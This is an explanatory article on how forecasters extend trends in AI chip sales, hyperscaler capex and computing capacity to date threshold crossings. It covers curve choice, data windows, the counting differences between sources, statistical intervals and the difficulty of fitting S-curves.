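# Projecting AI compute spending and chip sales, and how far the projected dates can be trusted

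## What is being projected, and how a trend yields a date

A compute projection extends a past trend in spending on AI hardware or in sales of AI chips. Compute is the computing power that companies use to develop and run AI, or the hardware that supplies it. Forecasters fit a curve to several years of figures, extend it, and read off the date when it reaches a level they care about, such as a trillion dollars a year. The sums are already large. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings (capital expenditure, or capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

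### AI chips and their buyers

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialised for the vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions behind AI models, many of which it performs at once. The American company Nvidia sells the most. Google and Amazon design their own, called TPU and Trainium respectively. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use.

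Those two shares differ because chips vary greatly in speed. To add them up, analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the rated speed of a single Nvidia H100. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022 at about $34,000. It cost six times as much as the company's 2016 flagship but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Chips sold, dollars spent and computing capacity added therefore grow at different rates, so a date projected for one does not apply to the others.

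Most of the hardware goes to a few companies. Forecasters call the largest data centre owners hyperscalers, usually meaning Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They use some of it themselves and rent out the rest, including to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. All five are public companies and must file quarterly accounts, so their capex is the easiest way to track AI hardware spending, and many projections start from it.

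### Who needs the dates

A company pays for a data centre up front and earns the money back over years. Investors and lenders therefore want to know how long the biggest buyers can keep paying out of their own income, and when they will have to borrow. The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings has studied how six of them are financing the expansion and what this means for their credit quality. Gibson (2026) reported on that work in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, a headline that projects when investment will pass a round number.

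Electricity planners have a harder problem, since power stations and transmission lines take years to build. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports, from research by the insurance broker Howden, that power demand from data centres is growing 19% a year while the grid is growing 2%. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to double by 2030 and use by AI-focused sites to triple.

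Spending projections matter to these planners because spending translates into power demand at a fairly steady rate. Chips deliver more computation per watt every year, but also more per dollar, and Epoch AI finds that the two improvements roughly cancel, so the power drawn per dollar of AI chips has stayed about flat. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. At that price, a trillion dollars a year spent entirely on such sites would add about 26 gigawatts annually. All the AI data centres in the world had a capacity of roughly tens of gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. A planner who expects spending to reach a trillion dollars a year therefore wants to know whether that will happen in 2027 or 2031.

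Regulators also have an interest in these projections, because several governments impose obligations on developers whose AI models were trained with more than a set amount of compute. As hardware becomes cheaper and more plentiful, more developers will exceed that threshold, so legislators who set one need some idea of how soon it will cover ordinary models as well as exceptional ones.

People who forecast AI itself are also projecting spending, knowingly or not, if they expect AI to keep improving at its recent pace because compute keeps growing at its recent pace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the number of chips and its growth rate "a key factor" in the field's ability to do research and to train and deploy models. Some developers' spending on compute has been growing much faster than the total. Anthropic's is rising about fourfold a year, while hyperscaler capex has grown 70% a year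 since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. One buyer's spending can grow faster than the whole market's only until that buyer takes up most of the supply. Epoch AI has argued that the overall buildout would have to speed up for scaling to continue, and that with AI capex already approaching $1 trillion a year, this would take "dramatic economic changes".

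### Constant factors and constant amounts

Suppose a company spent $100 million on chips in year 0 and $200 million in year 1. What will it spend in year 4?

One analyst notes that spending doubled and assumes that it will double every year, which gives $1.6 billion in year 4. This is exponential growth, in which a quantity is multiplied by the same number each year, so its yearly gain is proportional to its size. That number is called the growth factor, and here it is 2. A second analyst notes that spending rose by $100 million and assumes that it will rise by the same amount every year. This is linear growth, and it gives $500 million in year 4.

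Suppose we want to know when the company's spending will pass $1 billion a year. That level is the threshold, and the date at which a projected curve reaches it is the crossing date. The first analyst's crossing date falls between year 3 and year 4, and the second's falls in year 9. Both projections fit the two known figures perfectly, so those figures give no reason to prefer either one. The third year's accounts would begin to separate them if spending were smooth enough for $300 million and $400 million to look clearly different, but real spending is often too uneven for that.

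Anything that grows by a constant factor each year also takes a constant time to double, called its doubling time. This is one year in the example, about sixteen months at a growth factor of 1.7 (70% a year), and about nine months at 2.5. With this kind of growth, doubling the threshold delays the crossing by one doubling time. Raising the threshold from $1 billion to $2 billion therefore delays the first analyst's crossing by one year, but it delays the second analyst's by ten.

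### The logarithmic scale

Exponential growth is hard to read on a chart with ordinary axes. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a company that sells $1,000 worth of goods in its first year and doubles its sales every year after that, reaching about $2 million in the twelfth year. On an ordinary chart, the curve lies almost flat for years and then shoots nearly straight up, which hides the steady growth rate.

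A logarithmic scale solves this by giving equal space to equal multiples. Each step up an ordinary axis adds the same amount (100, 200, 300), while each step up a logarithmic axis multiplies by the same number (100, 1,000, 10,000). The height of a point depends on the logarithm of its value. A number's base-10 logarithm is the power to which 10 must be raised to produce it, so the logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Doubling any number adds about 0.30 to its logarithm, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The two analysts' projections, in millions of dollars, show the effect.

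| Year | Doubling every year | Logarithm | Adding 100 every year | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.00 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 200 | 2.30 | 200 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 400 | 2.60 | 300 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 800 | 2.90 | 400 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 3.20 | 500 | 2.70 |

The logarithms of the doubling series rise by 0.30 every year, so they form a straight line on a chart. Those of the other series rise by less each year, so steady linear growth appears as a curve that flattens. Forecasters who believe the growth factor is constant therefore plot their data on a logarithmic scale and extend a straight line through the points. If they are right, future values will fall on that line. The threshold is a horizontal line, here at 3.00 for $1 billion, and the crossing date is where the two lines meet.

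The scale also affects how readers judge growth, since a straight line on a logarithmic chart can represent an extra trillion dollars. People grossly underestimate exponential growth whether they see it as numbers or as graphs, according to earlier research cited in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. In an experiment in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants with ordinary charts answered around 90% of questions about reading values correctly, but around 40% of them went wrong when they had to compare curves and predict future growth. Participants with logarithmic charts did better on that prediction but read values less accurately, because they treated the small marks between the labels as evenly spaced. When asked to estimate growth, participants with ordinary charts guessed too low and those with logarithmic charts guessed too high.

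### The five steps

However elaborate the statistics, anyone who extends a trend to a date makes five choices.

1. A series: the figures to extend, such as the capex of five companies or the number of chips sold worldwide.
2. A curve: exponential, linear, or some shape that levels off.
3. A data window: the first and last dates of the observations that the curve has to fit.
4. An anchor: the level from which the projection sets out, either the last observation or the value of the fitted curve at that date.
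5. A threshold: the level whose crossing is to be dated.

A projection that Epoch AI published in June 2026 shows all five elements. It estimated when the five hyperscalers' capex would overtake their operating cash flow, the cash that their businesses generate before any investment. The series was cash paid for property and equipment, taken from the companies' filings. It excluded new finance leases, which commit a company to future payments but cost it little cash at signing. The curve was exponential, and the data window ran from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. The anchor was the fitted line rather than the latest quarter's figure. Unusually, the threshold was also moving, because operating cash flow was growing at about 23% a year, against 70% for capex. The two lines met around the third quarter of 2026.

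Epoch AI also reported how other choices shifted the date. Starting the cash flow fit at various earlier points, as far back as the first quarter of 2022, put the crossing between roughly the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonal patterns (Amazon, for one, collects much of its cash at the end of the year) delayed it by about a quarter. These shifts are small, but the crossing was so close that they could hardly have been larger. The choice of series mattered far more. For Oracle alone the crossing had already happened, and for Microsoft alone it was around the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI called its lines "simple extrapolations of the existing trends" and did not offer them as its considered forecast.

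The choices can change the projected date more when the threshold is further away. Three projections, though, all put capex above $1 trillion a year in 2027. The trend in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) passes that level in 2027, as does the average of analysts' forecasts charted by the investment company Vanguard in *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the market research firm TrendForce, which counts nine companies, four of them Chinese, projects a total above $1.5 trillion that year.

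The projections no longer agree if the threshold is raised to $1.5 trillion. TrendForce's nine companies still pass it in 2027. Epoch AI's five, growing 70% a year from a projected $770 billion in 2026, reach about $1.3 trillion in 2027 and pass $1.5 trillion in 2028. The analysts' figures in Vanguard's chart stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. The projections differ partly because TrendForce counts nine companies and Epoch AI counts five, and partly because the analysts expect spending to level off while Epoch AI's trend continues to grow 70% a year.

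The choice of data window can matter as much. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added by chip sales each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A line fitted to 2023 alone gives a doubling time of under five months, while the later data give about nine. Both fits are defensible, but their projections differ greatly after several years.

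## What the sales and spending figures count

The same AI chip can appear in several statistics. If Microsoft buys a rack of Nvidia chips and rents it to OpenAI, Nvidia books the sale as revenue, Microsoft reports the purchase as capex, and OpenAI pays rent for years afterwards. Forecasters project all of these figures, as well as estimates of the number of chips sold across the industry and the computing capacity they provide. Adding these series together would count the same hardware more than once.

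### Chip makers' revenue

Nvidia (2026) reported data centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026, up 117% from a year earlier, and $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 110%. Growth was slower in the same quarter of 2025, when revenue rose 66% to $51.2 billion.

These figures cover more than chips. Nvidia's data centre division also sells networking equipment, such as the cables and switches that join chips into clusters. Nvidia reports its chip revenue as "compute", which includes a little software and cloud rental and has made up 80–85% of the division's total in recent years. The figures cover only Nvidia. Google buys the chips it designs through Broadcom, another chip company, so those sales appear in Broadcom's accounts. AMD, a smaller competitor of Nvidia, does not report sales of AI chips separately from those of ordinary server processors.

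According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, $60.1 billion of the latest quarter's data centre revenue came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from everyone else, including smaller AI cloud companies and industrial firms. Sales to these other customers rose 195% in a year, which implies that sales to hyperscalers rose about 71%. A forecaster who follows only the hyperscalers would miss the faster-growing part of Nvidia's data centre business.

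Nvidia's quarters vary in length, which can distort its growth rate. The company expects total revenue of about $130 billion in its next quarter, 12% more than the $115.8 billion of the last one, but the next quarter is a week longer, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. US securities regulators have also opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, but if Nvidia had to restate its revenue, every estimate based on it would change too.

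### From revenue to a number of chips

Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's compute revenue and assumes that 95–99% of it comes from hardware. It then divides each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia does not publish that split consistently, so the researchers rely on what its executives tell investors. Those executives said, for example, that Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100's, brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025.

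The researchers then set a price range for each chip model from press reports and analysts' estimates, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for the main Blackwell chip of that time. Dividing revenue by price gives the number sold. At $37,000 each, $11 billion in revenue means about 300,000 chips, and the low and high ends of the price range give about 330,000 and 260,000. Some customers buy complete servers, which raises Nvidia's revenue per chip, but the price ranges are wide enough to allow for this.

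In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave shipment figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said that Nvidia had shipped four million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its successor, the H200) and six million of the Blackwell generation outside China through October. The Blackwell figure counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so it corresponds to three million chips. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

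The evidence for other designers is thinner. To estimate the number of Google's chips, the researchers divide its estimated payments to Broadcom, about $12 billion in 2025, by a price they work out from component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium2, they first used evidence about data centres to estimate 2.5 million chips by the end of 2025, about 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon later disclosed. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis, though the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. The dataset omits Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips and those of Intel and various start-ups. Epoch AI thinks that together these make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

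Epoch AI says most of the dataset's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of roughly 2, though the width varies with the evidence. For Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, the interval for the third quarter of 2025 runs from 461,000 to 638,000 units. For Google's TPU v7, which was new then, it runs from 24,000 to 78,000. An estimate that is too high by the same proportion in every quarter still gives the right growth rate, so errors that change over time distort a trend more.

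Finally, Epoch AI converts Nvidia's fiscal quarters, which end in late January, April, July and October, to calendar quarters by assuming that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter. For example, July to September 2026 contains 26 days of the fiscal quarter in which Nvidia's data centre revenue was $89.0 billion and 66 days of the next, in which it was $107.6 billion. Each fiscal quarter has 91 days, so the calendar quarter gets 26/91 of the first amount and 66/91 of the second, or about $103 billion in total. This method spreads sudden changes in sales over neighbouring quarters.

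In the table that Epoch AI generated in January 2026, Nvidia's figures for the last quarter of 2025 stop on 26 October, when its fiscal quarter ended. The table shows 180,000 B300 chips for that quarter, compared with 541,000 in the one before. The rows are labelled as incomplete, but a forecaster who overlooked the label would mistake the missing data for a collapse in sales.

### Computing capacity and dollars

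To convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), Epoch AI divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's maximum, then multiplies by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation is a calculation with numbers stored in eight binary digits, a compact format common in AI. A TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

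The January 2026 estimates, added up for all of Nvidia's AI chips, show how far the growth of units, dollars and capacity can diverge.

| Nvidia AI chips sold | July–September 2024 | July–September 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 0.97 |
| Value at estimated prices | $23.1 billion | $39.5 billion | 1.71 |
| Capacity in H100e | 0.83 million | 2.37 million | 2.85 |

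Nvidia sold slightly fewer chips in 2025 than in 2024, but their total value rose 71% and their total computing capacity almost tripled. Most of the 2024 chips were H100s and H200s, which cost about $25,000 each. Most of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, which cost $37,000 to $43,000 each but count as 2.5 H100s. The price of one H100-equivalent (H100e) of capacity therefore fell from about $25,000 to between $15,000 and $17,000.

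Capacity grows by the growth factor of spending times the growth factor of capacity per dollar. In the table, spending grew by a factor of 1.71 and capacity per dollar by 1.67, so capacity grew by a factor of 2.85. The gain in capacity per dollar was unusually large because it came with a change of chip generation. Over the longer run, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, if spending grows 70% a year, the capacity added each year grows by a factor of about 2.2.

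Capacity per dollar also depends on who makes the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $5,000 per H100e for the TPU v7, less than a third of the figure for Nvidia's B300. If buyers move from Nvidia's chips to Google's, capacity per dollar rises even if neither company improves its products. This may already be affecting total capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's figure, although the number of chips rose only about 65%.

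Higher component prices, by contrast, raise spending without adding capacity. In Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026), Baron Fung, an analyst at the market research firm Dell'Oro, says that hyperscalers have attributed part of their higher capex to component costs, and that Microsoft specifically mentioned memory.

H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated computing speed, but inference, the running of a trained model, also needs plenty of memory and fast communication between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that takes memory and communication into account. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that agentic inference capacity, the capacity to run models as agents that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If both rates held,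 agentic inference capacity would grow tenfold in about 18 months and rated computing capacity in about 29.

Prices also suggest that rated speed is an incomplete measure. Nvidia's H20, a chip it slowed down to comply with US export rules for China, counts as only 0.15 H100e, but customers paid about $12,000 for it, almost half the price of an H100. Chinese buyers may have paid this much partly because they had little choice, but they may also have valued features that the rating doesn't measure.

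### Flow and stock

Chip sales and capex are flows: they measure what buyers add in a quarter or a year. The computing capacity in the world's data centres is a stock, which has built up over several years. While purchases grow at a steady rate, the stock grows at the same rate. Let *F* be this year's purchases and *g* the yearly growth factor. Purchases were *F*/*g* last year, *F*/*g*² the year before, and so on, so the stock is

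*S* = *F* × (1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² + …) = *F* × *g*/(*g* − 1).

The multiplier *g*/(*g* − 1) is the same every year, so the stock *S* grows as fast as yearly purchases *F*. If *g* is 2.5, for example, the stock is always 1.67 times the latest year's purchases. If owners scrap chips after a fixed number of years, the multiplier is smaller but still constant.

The growth rates of purchases and of the stock diverge when growth speeds up or slows down, because the stock still includes everything bought before the change. This would happen, for example, if purchases grew sixfold a year for a long time and their growth then slowed to 2.5-fold, roughly the slowdown that Epoch AI found after 2023.

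| Year | Purchases | Growth factor | Stock | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.0 | 120 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 250 | 2.5 | 370 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 625 | 2.5 | 995 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 2.5 | 2,558 | 2.6 |

Purchases slow at once, while the stock's growth takes about three years to approach the new rate. Epoch AI's estimates show a similar gap in 2025, with the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripling while the capacity added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. A forecaster who used the threefold growth to project chip sales would have overestimated them.

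The stock reached about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it tripled that year, buyers added about 13 million. If sales then stayed flat in 2026, the stock would still grow by two thirds.

Published estimates do not always make clear whether a growth rate refers to sales or to total capacity. Epoch AI says total available capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it fitted that trend to quarterly sales.

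Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running, because owners need time to install them and Nvidia may book a sale to a server manufacturer before the final customer receives them. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running by then if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks.

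### What companies mean by capex

A company can obtain buildings and servers by paying cash, signing a finance lease, or signing an operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rental. On earnings calls, Alphabet and Oracle count only cash payments as capex. Microsoft adds new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for. Meta adds repayments on its finance leases, but not the value of new ones.

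Epoch AI therefore ignores the companies' own totals and adds up the cash purchases and new finance leases in their regulatory filings. It omits operating leases, for which the data are less detailed, and has to estimate Meta's and Oracle's new finance leases from other entries.

Finance leases matter most for Microsoft. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a blog's yearly tally of the largest spenders, puts Microsoft's 2025 capex at $118 billion, including $29 billion in finance leases. Counting these leases can also make forecasts differ. FactSet (2026) notes that Microsoft's guidance is higher than analysts' estimates because it includes items such as finance leases.

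Some data centres aren't counted in any version of capex. Meta has placed a $27 billion project in Louisiana in a separate legal entity and owns 20% of it. Meta has committed to renting the buildings and will record the rent as an operating expense. If more companies do the same, capex could level off while construction continues to grow.

Capex also includes much that is not AI hardware. The hyperscalers attribute its growth to AI but do not publish AI's share of the total. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the money pays for future capacity, such as data centre leases and power contracts, and for maintaining existing systems. Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of how much goes to its chips and networking equipment. It took in $60.1 billion from hyperscalers in the latest quarter, less than a third of the more than $210 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta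 spent in the third quarter of 2026, although the periods and groups of companies do not match exactly.

### Why totals for the same year differ

For 2025, Epoch AI counts nearly $500 billion of capex at five hyperscalers, while the blog Platformonomics counts $416 billion. Both figures include finance leases, but the lower one leaves out Oracle. Oracle probably does not explain the whole gap. According to Platformonomics, Amazon's capex rose by about $51 billion in 2025, roughly as much as Oracle has spent in its history, so Oracle's spending in a single year must be smaller. The rest of the gap probably comes from different ways of valuing leases.

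Two counts can also agree by coincidence. Vanguard and Platformonomics both show $416 billion for 2025, though Vanguard doesn't name the companies it includes. For 2024, Vanguard shows $241 billion and Platformonomics $251 billion, so spending grew 73% by Vanguard's count and 66% by Platformonomics's.

Counting more companies does not necessarily produce a much larger total. MTN Consulting's *Hyperscale Market Tracker 4Q25* covers about twenty, including Apple, Alibaba and Tencent, and puts their combined capex at more than $500 billion. If that is only slightly above Epoch AI's figure for five companies, MTN Consulting probably defines capex more narrowly.

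Dell'Oro has by far the largest total, $726 billion for 2025, up 57% from the year before. It covers data centres worldwide, regardless of owner, and includes non-AI equipment. Subtracting Epoch AI's hyperscaler total leaves about $230 billion for all other owners. Their true spending was probably higher, because hyperscaler capex also covers things other than data centres. Of the $134.7 billion that Platformonomics counts for Amazon, only $96.5 billion went to its cloud division. The rest paid for warehouses, trucks, satellites and other things, so a forecaster who counts the full $134.7 billion as AI infrastructure spending overstates the amount by nearly $40 billion.

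These differences affect the projected dates. Dell'Oro expects worldwide data centre capex to grow by more than 50% in 2026 and pass $1 trillion that year. The projections for hyperscalers alone reach $1 trillion in 2027.

### AI companies' own bills

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their spending on it is mainly an operating cost. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's bill has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

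The evidence for these bills is weaker than the evidence for the hyperscalers' capex. Epoch AI based its breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 costs on reports by The Information, some of which gave the company's own "optimistic" projections. OpenAI's figures probably leave out the computing power that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers, which might add about 25% to OpenAI's total.

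A company's bill can also grow at a different rate from its computing capacity. The power capacity of the data centres that OpenAI rents roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The hourly price of renting an AI chip also rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, so a customer that rented the same amount of compute at current prices would have paid about 30% more.

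At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the AI computing capacity in operation. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's capacity tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

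## Fitting a curve: exponential, linear and levelling-off growth

A forecaster usually has a dozen or more quarters of data, and no simple curve passes through every point. The standard way to choose a curve is least squares, which picks the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. An observation's residual is how far it lies above or below the curve.

Let *y* be the quantity, such as the capacity sold in a quarter, and *t* the time in years. The two basic models are:

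- exponential growth: ln *y* = *a* + *bt*
- linear growth: *y* = *a* + *bt*

Here ln is the natural logarithm (base e, about 2.718) and Σ is the sum over all observations. Least squares finds the *a* and *b* that minimise Σ(ln *y* − *a* − *bt*)² for the exponential model, which is called a log-linear fit, and Σ(*y* − *a* − *bt*)² for the linear model.

Log-linear and linear fits weight errors differently. The difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the values, so in a log-linear fit a quarter that falls 20% below the line counts the same whether the line is at 70,000 units or 4 million. In a linear fit, the miss is 14,000 units at the lower level and 800,000 at the higher, and after squaring, the larger miss counts more than 3,000 times as much. The largest values, which are usually the latest, therefore mostly determine a linear fit.

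In a log-linear fit with slope *b*, ln *y* rises by *b* each year, which multiplies *y* by e to the power *b*, also written exp(*b*). A slope of 1.194 gives an annual growth factor of 3.3. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by *b*, here 0.693/1.194 = 0.58 years, or about seven months.

### The 3.3-fold estimate

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a log-linear regression to the computing capacity sold each quarter since 2022. It estimated that capacity sold grew 3.3x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. That interval corresponds to a doubling time of six to eight months.

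The underlying estimates for each chip add up to the following totals, in thousands of H100e.

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | incomplete | 71 | 74 | 91 |
| 2023 | 117 | 245 | 394 | 534 |
| 2024 | 925 | 1,119 | 1,361 | 1,903 |
| 2025 | 2,718 | 3,047 | 3,892 | incomplete |

A log-linear fit to these fourteen quarters gives growth of 3.9x a year, noticeably higher than the published figure. Including the incomplete quarters at either end as if they were full ones lowers the result to 3.4x. The published fit may have included them, but Epoch AI's description of its method doesn't make this clear.

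The data also cover more companies from 2024 onward. Nvidia's data go back to early 2022 and Google's to late 2022, but those for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024. Epoch AI expects this to have little effect on the growth rate because these three companies made up less than 10% of the total when they were added. That is true of all the capacity sold up to March 2024, but they made up a quarter of the capacity sold in the first three months of 2024, and the regression uses quarterly sales. Without them, the same fourteen quarters give growth of 3.6x instead of 3.9x. The true figure probably lies between the two, since all three were selling some chips before 2024.

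A straight line through the unlogged totals fits the data much worse. It rises by 278,000 H100e a quarter, starts at minus 632,000 in the spring of 2022, and ends about 904,000 below the last observation.

### What the interval covers

Epoch AI calculated its interval from the standard error of the slope, which measures how much the slope would vary with different random scatter in the observations. The formula is *s*/√Σ(*t* − *t̄*)², where *s* is the typical size of a residual, *t* is the date of each observation and *t̄* is the average date. More scatter widens the interval, and a longer series narrows it. If the logarithm of sales follows a straight line, and each quarter's deviation from it is independent of the others, 90% of intervals calculated this way will contain the true slope.

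The residuals in the fourteen-quarter fit are probably not independent. The first observation is above the line, the next three are below it, the next eight are above it and the last two are below it. Neighbouring residuals have a correlation of about 0.5, plausibly because a big order or a shortage can last for several quarters and because the conversion from Nvidia's fiscal quarters spreads sales over adjacent calendar quarters. Correlated quarters carry less information than independent ones, so the standard error should be larger. At this correlation, a common correction multiplies it by about 1.7, which would widen the interval from 3.5–4.3x to about 3.3–4.7x.

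The interval also leaves out some of the measurement error. The regression treats each sales estimate as exact, and it can't distinguish an error that grows over time from real growth in sales. In one known case, the error in the total is small. If the early estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 1.8 times too high in the third quarter of 2025, correcting it would lower that quarter's total by about 4%.

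The curve may also have the wrong shape, and the growth rate may change after the data end. These are larger sources of error, and no calculation based on the scatter around a line can account for either.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the line. A forecaster who wants to know what sales will be in a particular quarter needs a prediction interval, which also allows for that quarter's own deviation from the line. For a future date *t*\*, and with *n* observations, the standard errors on the logarithmic scale are:

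- for the line: *s*√(1/*n* + (*t*\* − *t̄*)²/Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²)
- for a new observation: *s*√(1 + 1/*n* + (*t*\* − *t̄*)²/Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²)

The confidence interval for the line and the prediction interval for a single quarter both widen as the projected date *t*\* moves away from the middle of the data. Extending the fourteen-quarter fit by a year gives sales of 20 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. The 90% confidence interval for the line is 15 to 27 million, and the 90% prediction interval for that quarter's sales is 12 to 32 million.

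Even the wider interval assumes that sales keep following the fitted line. If they had grown 2.5-fold from their level in the third quarter of 2025, close to the rate since 2024, they would have reached 9.7 million, which is outside the interval. Part of the gap between the line and that figure already existed when the data ended, when the line was at 5.1 million and actual sales were 3.9 million.

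### Bends in the line

The runs of residuals suggest that growth was faster at first and slower later. One remedy is a piecewise fit, which joins two straight lines at a date called a breakpoint:

ln *y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

The slope is *b* before the breakpoint *τ* and *b* + *c* after it. A forecaster can choose *τ* in advance, based on an event such as a product release, or try every possible date and keep the one that fits best. Trying every date makes a break look more certain than it is, because some date will nearly always improve the fit by chance. A break also leaves fewer observations for estimating the latest slope, which is the one that matters to the projection.

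Another option is to add a quadratic term, ln *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*², which lets the growth rate change gradually. When this curve is fitted to the fourteen quarters, its growth factor falls from 5.6 in the spring of 2022 to 2.7 in the summer of 2025. It projects 10.4 million H100e for the third quarter of 2026, about half the straight-line projection. The evidence for the bend is weak, because the 90% interval for *c* only just excludes zero and the 95% interval includes it. A quadratic also keeps bending at the same rate, so this one peaks in early 2030 and then falls purely because of its formula.

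### S-curves and their ceilings

A curve that levels off without falling is a more natural way to describe a limit. The best known is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve (or sigmoid) that solves the equation

*y*′ = *k*(1 − *y*/*L*)*y*

where *y*′ is the speed of growth, *k* the initial growth rate and *L* the ceiling. While *y* is far below *L*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. Growth is steepest at half the ceiling, called the inflection point, and then fades.

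The early part of the curve contains almost no information about the ceiling, *L*. The table compares unlimited growth of 3.3x a year with two logistic curves that start at the same level and growth rate, one with a ceiling ten times as high as the other's.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
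| 3 | 35.9 | 34.7 | 26.6 |
| 4 | 119 | 106 | 54 |
| 6 | 1,291 | 564 | 93 |

The logistic curves differ by 9% after two years. The chip sales data are typically more than 20% above or below their fitted line, and scatter of that size would hide the difference.

In practice, prediction is even harder, because nobody knows that the true curve is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) replaces the bracketed term in the logistic equation with a general damping function, which describes how growth weakens as *y* rises. If damping begins only at half the ceiling, growth is purely exponential until then, and even infinitely many perfect observations from before that point would fit every sufficiently high ceiling equally well. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* shows the same problem with five curves that start out nearly identical but, depending on the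 damping, level off at 0.5, 0.67, 1 or 2, or never.

Software will usually return an estimate of the ceiling anyway. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits to early data tend to err in the same way, placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. A logistic curve fitted to the hyperscalers' capex would therefore tend to show spending levelling off after about one more doubling, whether or not any limit existed there. Similarly, geologists had good reason to think the supply of oil was finite, but for decades they and others predicted an imminent peak in world production while production kept rising.

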